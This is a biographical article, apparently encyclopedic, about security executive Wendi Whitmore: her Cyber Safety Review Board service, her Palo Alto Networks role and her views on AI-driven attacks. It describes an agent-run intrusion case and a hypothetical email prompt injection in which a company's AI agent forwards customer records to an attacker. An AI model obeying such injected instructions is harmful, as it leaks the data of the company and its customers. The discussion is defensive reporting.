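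The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) does not list Whitmore among its 12 participants, though she was still a board member. She had probably recused herself. Silvers told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that Adkins had stepped aside because Google competes with Microsoft, and that "a handful of other board members" had done the same. Palo Alto Networks also competes with Microsoft in security software. Of the seven private-sector members who had worked on the Lapsus$ review, only Adkins, Whitmore and Katie Moussouris, the head of a small security firm, were missing from this one. But Silvers did not name Whitmore in his explanation, and the report does not explain her absence.

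### Conflicts of interest

Her absence is relevant to the main objection to the Board's design, which was that executives of security companies were judging incidents that involved their competitors and customers. They might go easy on a customer, be hard on a rival, or learn things in confidence that would help their employers. For instance, CrowdStrike and Mandiant both gave information to the Board for its Log4j review. Whitmore, a Board member, had worked for both companies and was then an executive at a competing response firm.

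The Board had rules against conflicts of interest. Private members served unpaid and in a personal capacity, and they filed financial disclosures and took ethics training every year. They had to step aside from a review if career ethics lawyers at the Department of Homeland Security found a conflict, such as when the review examined products made by their employer or a competitor, according to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). The department's *Cyber Safety Review Board Charter* (2023) also barred members from using what they learned to benefit their employers. Members who broke the rules risked removal and, in some cases, criminal penalties.

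Recusal works best when one company is at the centre of an incident. The Microsoft review suggests that it could work, since the Board produced its harshest report without its deputy chair. Recusal is much less useful in a case like Log4j, which affected almost every organisation with a network. Hardly any private members would have been left if everyone whose employer had a stake had stepped aside. The Log4j review also recommended that organisations invest in tools to find vulnerable software, which Palo Alto Networks and other security companies sell. The advice was sound and long established, but it shows how a member's employer could benefit without anyone breaking a rule.

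Outsiders also had trouble checking how the rules worked, because the Board's reports listed who took part but not who had stepped aside or why. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wanted a "robust public process" for handling conflicts and suggested adding some full-time members, like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. It did not propose eliminating part-time members, whose day jobs kept their knowledge of the industry current. In Senate testimony, Herr (2024) pointed out that the Board needed independence from government interests as well as commercial ones. Officials from CISA and the National Security Agency could end up reviewing their own agencies' work.

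### Departure and the end of the Board

Whitmore left the Board in May 2024, after a little over two years. Moussouris, Chris Novak of Verizon and Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security left with her, according to Potomac Officers Club's *DHS, CISA Name New Cyber Safety Review Board Members*. Easterly thanked all four (Department of Homeland Security, 2024). Private members served two-year terms, which the department could renew, so the timing suggests an ordinary end of term.

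She was therefore not among the members the Trump administration dismissed in January 2025. The department ended all memberships of its advisory boards that month, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that the acting secretary wrote of "eliminating the misuse of resources" in a memo.

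In February Troy Edgar, the nominee for deputy secretary, told senators that the department planned to re-establish the Board "at the right time", Cybersecurity Dive reported. A group of senators wrote to the department on 30 May 2025, demanding that it do so immediately, according to Senator Warner's office (2025). The Board's charter was due to expire that September unless the department renewed it.

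## Chief security intelligence officer at Palo Alto Networks

By July 2025 Whitmore had handed over Unit 42 and become Palo Alto Networks' chief security intelligence officer. She appears under that title in *From Disruption to Dominance* (2025), a company magazine from that month by Temsamani, Isaksen and colleagues. She was still a senior vice president when she spoke to ITSPmagazine in 2024, so she changed jobs sometime in between. The company does not seem to have announced the change.

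Sam Rubin, a former Crypsis executive, almost certainly succeeded her. *Sam Rubin*, a speaker biography from a 2024 event, lists him as vice president of global operations, in charge of the team's work for clients. By July 2025 he was Unit 42's senior vice president of consulting and threat intelligence, nearly the same title Whitmore had held. Palo Alto Networks' *Sam Rubin* confirms his post but does not mention hers. In 2026 the company hired Sherrod DeGrippo from Microsoft as vice president of Unit 42 Threat Intelligence, according to Joseph's *Sherrod DeGrippo* (2026).

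### What the post involves

Whitmore "leads efforts to transform complex cyber threats into actionable intelligence", according to the company's biography. Aspen Digital's biography says the purpose is to help organisations build lasting resilience. Neither gives the size of her team or the results she is responsible for. At Unit 42 she ran a business, managing consultants and serving clients. Since then, her visible work has been writing articles and giving interviews about threats, the part of the job she traces back to her Air Force boss and the mile-high stack of paper.

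The title is easy to confuse with chief information security officer, or CISO. A CISO defends their employer's systems, which means deciding who can log in to what, running the team that watches the network, and answering to the board after a breach. Whitmore's biographies list no such duties for her at Palo Alto Networks, though other companies' CISOs are a large part of her audience.

### Faster attacks with familiar methods

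In the July 2025 magazine, Whitmore described an "arms race" over AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools and accounts to carry out tasks with limited human direction. She wrote that attackers could use them to "devise entirely new capabilities" and coordinate their efforts at great speed. "We're not seeing revolutionary types of attacks," she said sixteen months later in an interview with Jackson (2026), *Palo Alto Networks: Frontier AI brings more attacks, faster*. She was seeing known kinds of attack, carried out faster and on a larger scale.

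Whitmore attributes this to AI, which has cut the effort an attack requires. An old system that few people understood used to be fairly safe, because attackers had to study it first and could usually find an easier target. Whitmore says the most capable AI models remove that obscurity. She also described less skilled criminals, often working alone, who steal whatever they can and then ask for $50,000 or $100,000 for data that might have brought tens of millions. At IBM, by contrast, she had described patient criminals who chose their victims carefully.

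Whitmore did not say how much faster or more numerous attacks had become. The only large number in the interview is 14,000, the count of vulnerabilities that Palo Alto Networks found in open-source software and worked with the open-source community to patch. That count gives some indication of how many flaws attackers could exploit, but it doesn't measure how many attacks have happened. A patch also protects only those who install it, which took a very long time with Log4j.

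In April, Palo Alto Networks predicted that a deluge of AI-discovered flaws would show up in three to six months. "We're now in that time frame," Whitmore told Jackson in an interview published on 5 November. But the six months ended in October, so if the forecast was right, the deluge should already have arrived.

A real case from her old team supports her views on both speed and method. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes a ransom attack in which one person left most of the intrusion to AI agents. The attacker got in through a public API, an interface that programs use to exchange data. The agents then mapped the network, searched the victim's source code and took credentials that gave them full control of systems. They also triggered the automated process that builds and releases the company's software, and obtained the master keys to its cloud AI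 systems.

The agents used more than 50 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of known attack methods, and did not need a new zero-day, a flaw that has no fix yet. The whole operation took less than ten hours. Unit 42 estimates that human teams would have needed about two weeks. At the attacker's direction, an agent also left the victim an 80-page audit of its own weaknesses. Some of what Unit 42 knows about the AI tools comes from what the attacker said during ransom negotiations, but the investigators also found traces of agents at work, such as structured files that passed information from one to another.

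Ten hours is not especially quick for a data theft. In the July 2025 magazine, Rubin reported that intruders had taken data within five hours in a quarter of Unit 42's 2024 cases, and in under an hour in nearly a fifth. The later case stands out because the agents worked through several layers of defence and documented dozens of weaknesses in that time.

In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked further campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents with standard tools. They also work for Unit 42, so their findings are not independent of Whitmore's employer.

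The best support from outside the company comes from CrowdStrike, Whitmore's former employer. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reported that CrowdStrike executive Adam Meyers said attackers using agents now complete full intrusions in minutes, with 26 tracked in 30 days. CrowdStrike competes with Palo Alto Networks but sells protection against the same attacks, so it has a similar interest in the claim. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has also uncovered an allegedly fully automated cyberattack, according to a summary of Axios' *Palo Alto Networks CEO says AI demands a new focus*.

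These cases make Whitmore's claim about speed believable. Her claim about volume is harder to check, since 26 intrusions in a month don't measure attacks worldwide. In March 2026, Kevin Mandia, her first boss in the private sector, gave a reason to expect growth. He, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos told Otto (2026), in interviews for *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them. This is consistent with Whitmore's view that the techniques are old, because an attacker can use a newly discovered flaw and then steal passwords and move through the network in the usual way.

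### Her advice, and the forecast for 2026

Whitmore told Jackson that organisations should use AI to find and fix their own flaws before attackers find them. She said they should isolate whatever they cannot fix in time and cut detection and response times to "single-digit minutes". One way to protect an unfixed machine is virtual patching, which puts a filter in front of it to block traffic that would exploit the flaw. She also recommended giving people powerful access only for as long as they need it, much as she had after NotPetya.

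She finds attackers' impatience reassuring. When any hardening makes the job difficult, she said, "they move on to the next organisation". That was a sound rule when each attempt took a person's time, but it is hard to reconcile with her point that AI has removed much of the effort. An attacker whose agents can keep trying has less reason to leave, and the agents in the Unit 42 case got through one layer of security after another.

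Her view of whether attackers or defenders are winning has also been hard to reconcile with events. In *2026: The Year of the Defender*, published on the company's website on 18 November 2025, Whitmore (2025) forecast that defenders would "finally and decisively pull ahead" in 2026 because AI would let them combine their data and automate their responses. She suggested that a sign of this might be an autonomous security platform stopping a major AI-driven global attack within minutes, or insurers starting to offer large discounts to companies with fully autonomous security operations.

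Nine months later, Unit 42, the team Whitmore used to run, warned that AI had shifted the balance of power from defenders to attackers and that organisations were unprepared for what was coming (Kapko, 2026, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*). This was close to the reverse of her forecast.

Whitmore's own tone had changed by July 2026, when she told Cyber Magazine (2026) that "time is becoming the dominant risk variable", because AI can find and exploit flaws faster than organisations respond. She said the main question was no longer whether a company could stop an attack but whether it could keep operating through one, a much more modest aim than pulling decisively ahead.

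### AI agents as insiders

In the November 2025 article, Whitmore also warned about the agents that companies themselves install. She wrote that a rogue agent could become an insider threat, a term security teams normally use for employees who abuse their access.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent read incoming email and look up customer records so that it can answer enquiries. An attacker sends it an email with hidden instructions to collect the records and forward them. If the agent complies, the data leaves through an account the company itself set up. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or install a malicious program, so ordinary security software has less to detect. This is one form of what Whitmore calls "goal hijacking". In her article, she describes it as a coming risk and does not cite a case.

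The figure she attached to the warning is misleading. In a press release from Palo Alto Networks (2025) on the same day, she described a workforce "where autonomous agents outnumber humans by 82:1". The same release also gives 82:1 as the ratio of machine identities to human ones, and links to an announcement by CyberArk, a company that sells identity security. A machine identity is any credential that a program or device uses to identify itself, such as the key that lets a nightly backup script log in. Companies had many of these long before they had AI agents. Whitmore's article is more accurate in referring to "machines and agents", but neither version shows how many agents there are.

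A year later she told Jackson that she was watching an emerging problem of "agents gone wild." She advised companies to start by learning which models and connections they have let in, what commands these execute, and what their agents do in databases and on the internet. They should also manage each agent's access as they would an employee's. That limits what a hijacked agent can reach, though it will not stop the agent from following a false instruction within those limits.

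She said the blame falls on the CISO for now, but she expected responsibility to spread to the business leaders who choose to use the agents. She was curious how courts in different countries would decide liability after "some of the first major agentic breaches". The press release had predicted that by 2026 the first major lawsuits would hold executives personally liable for the actions of rogue AI. Whitmore's remark suggests that, as of November 2026, she had not yet seen such lawsuits.

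### What Palo Alto Networks sells

Palo Alto Networks sells protection against nearly everything Whitmore warns about. In the press release that called agents a new insider threat, the company said businesses would need "AI firewall governance tools" to control them, and linked to its own products. It launched its Frontier AI Critical Defense Program on 19 August (Palo Alto Networks, 2026), eight days before CyberScoop carried Unit 42's warning about the balance of power. In October it expanded Project Perception to deal with what it calls "agentic insiders", according to *Palo Alto Networks expands AI agent security project* (Lagonsin, 2026). Whitmore's remarks about agents gone wild appeared 16 days later.

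The same overlap exists with identity. In *Fighting AI with AI* (2026), Whitmore told Schwab Network, which makes programmes for investors, that compromised identity was the biggest risk to victims of cyberattacks. Palo Alto Networks has acquired CyberArk, the source of the 82:1 figure.

Neither Whitmore nor the company appears to have answered the objection that they profit from alarm. She has been open about the connection, telling Cyber Magazine that the new time pressure "reinforces the direction we're already driving toward", meaning the company's platform and its faster response. In *2026: The Year of the Defender*, she complained that fear had often dominated discussion of AI, and quoted a colleague, Lee Klarich, who believes the technology can help defenders far more than attackers. But the article's remedy is an integrated, AI-based security platform, the product Palo Alto Networks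 sells.

Organizations can follow much of her other advice without buying anything from Palo Alto Networks. In July 2025 she wrote that technology was no "magic bullet" and that staff should feel free to speak up when something looks wrong. She gives small businesses the standard advice to use multi-factor authentication and divide the network so that one compromised machine does not expose the rest. Her commercial interest matters most when she makes forecasts or quotes figures, because her audience usually cannot check them.

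### Advisory boards and teaching

Whitmore chairs the industry advisory board for Duke University's Master of Engineering in Cybersecurity and has an advisory role at the University of San Diego, according to the company's biography of her as of July 2026.

It also lists her as a member of the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Cybersecurity. The Forum's own profile of her was out of date in August 2026, when it still listed her as head of Unit 42.

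Whitmore seems to have stopped teaching at universities. A speaker biography for the Women in Tech Global Conference's *Women in Cyber* (2022) lists Carnegie Mellon and George Washington University as places where she "has taught", but her current company biography mentions neither.
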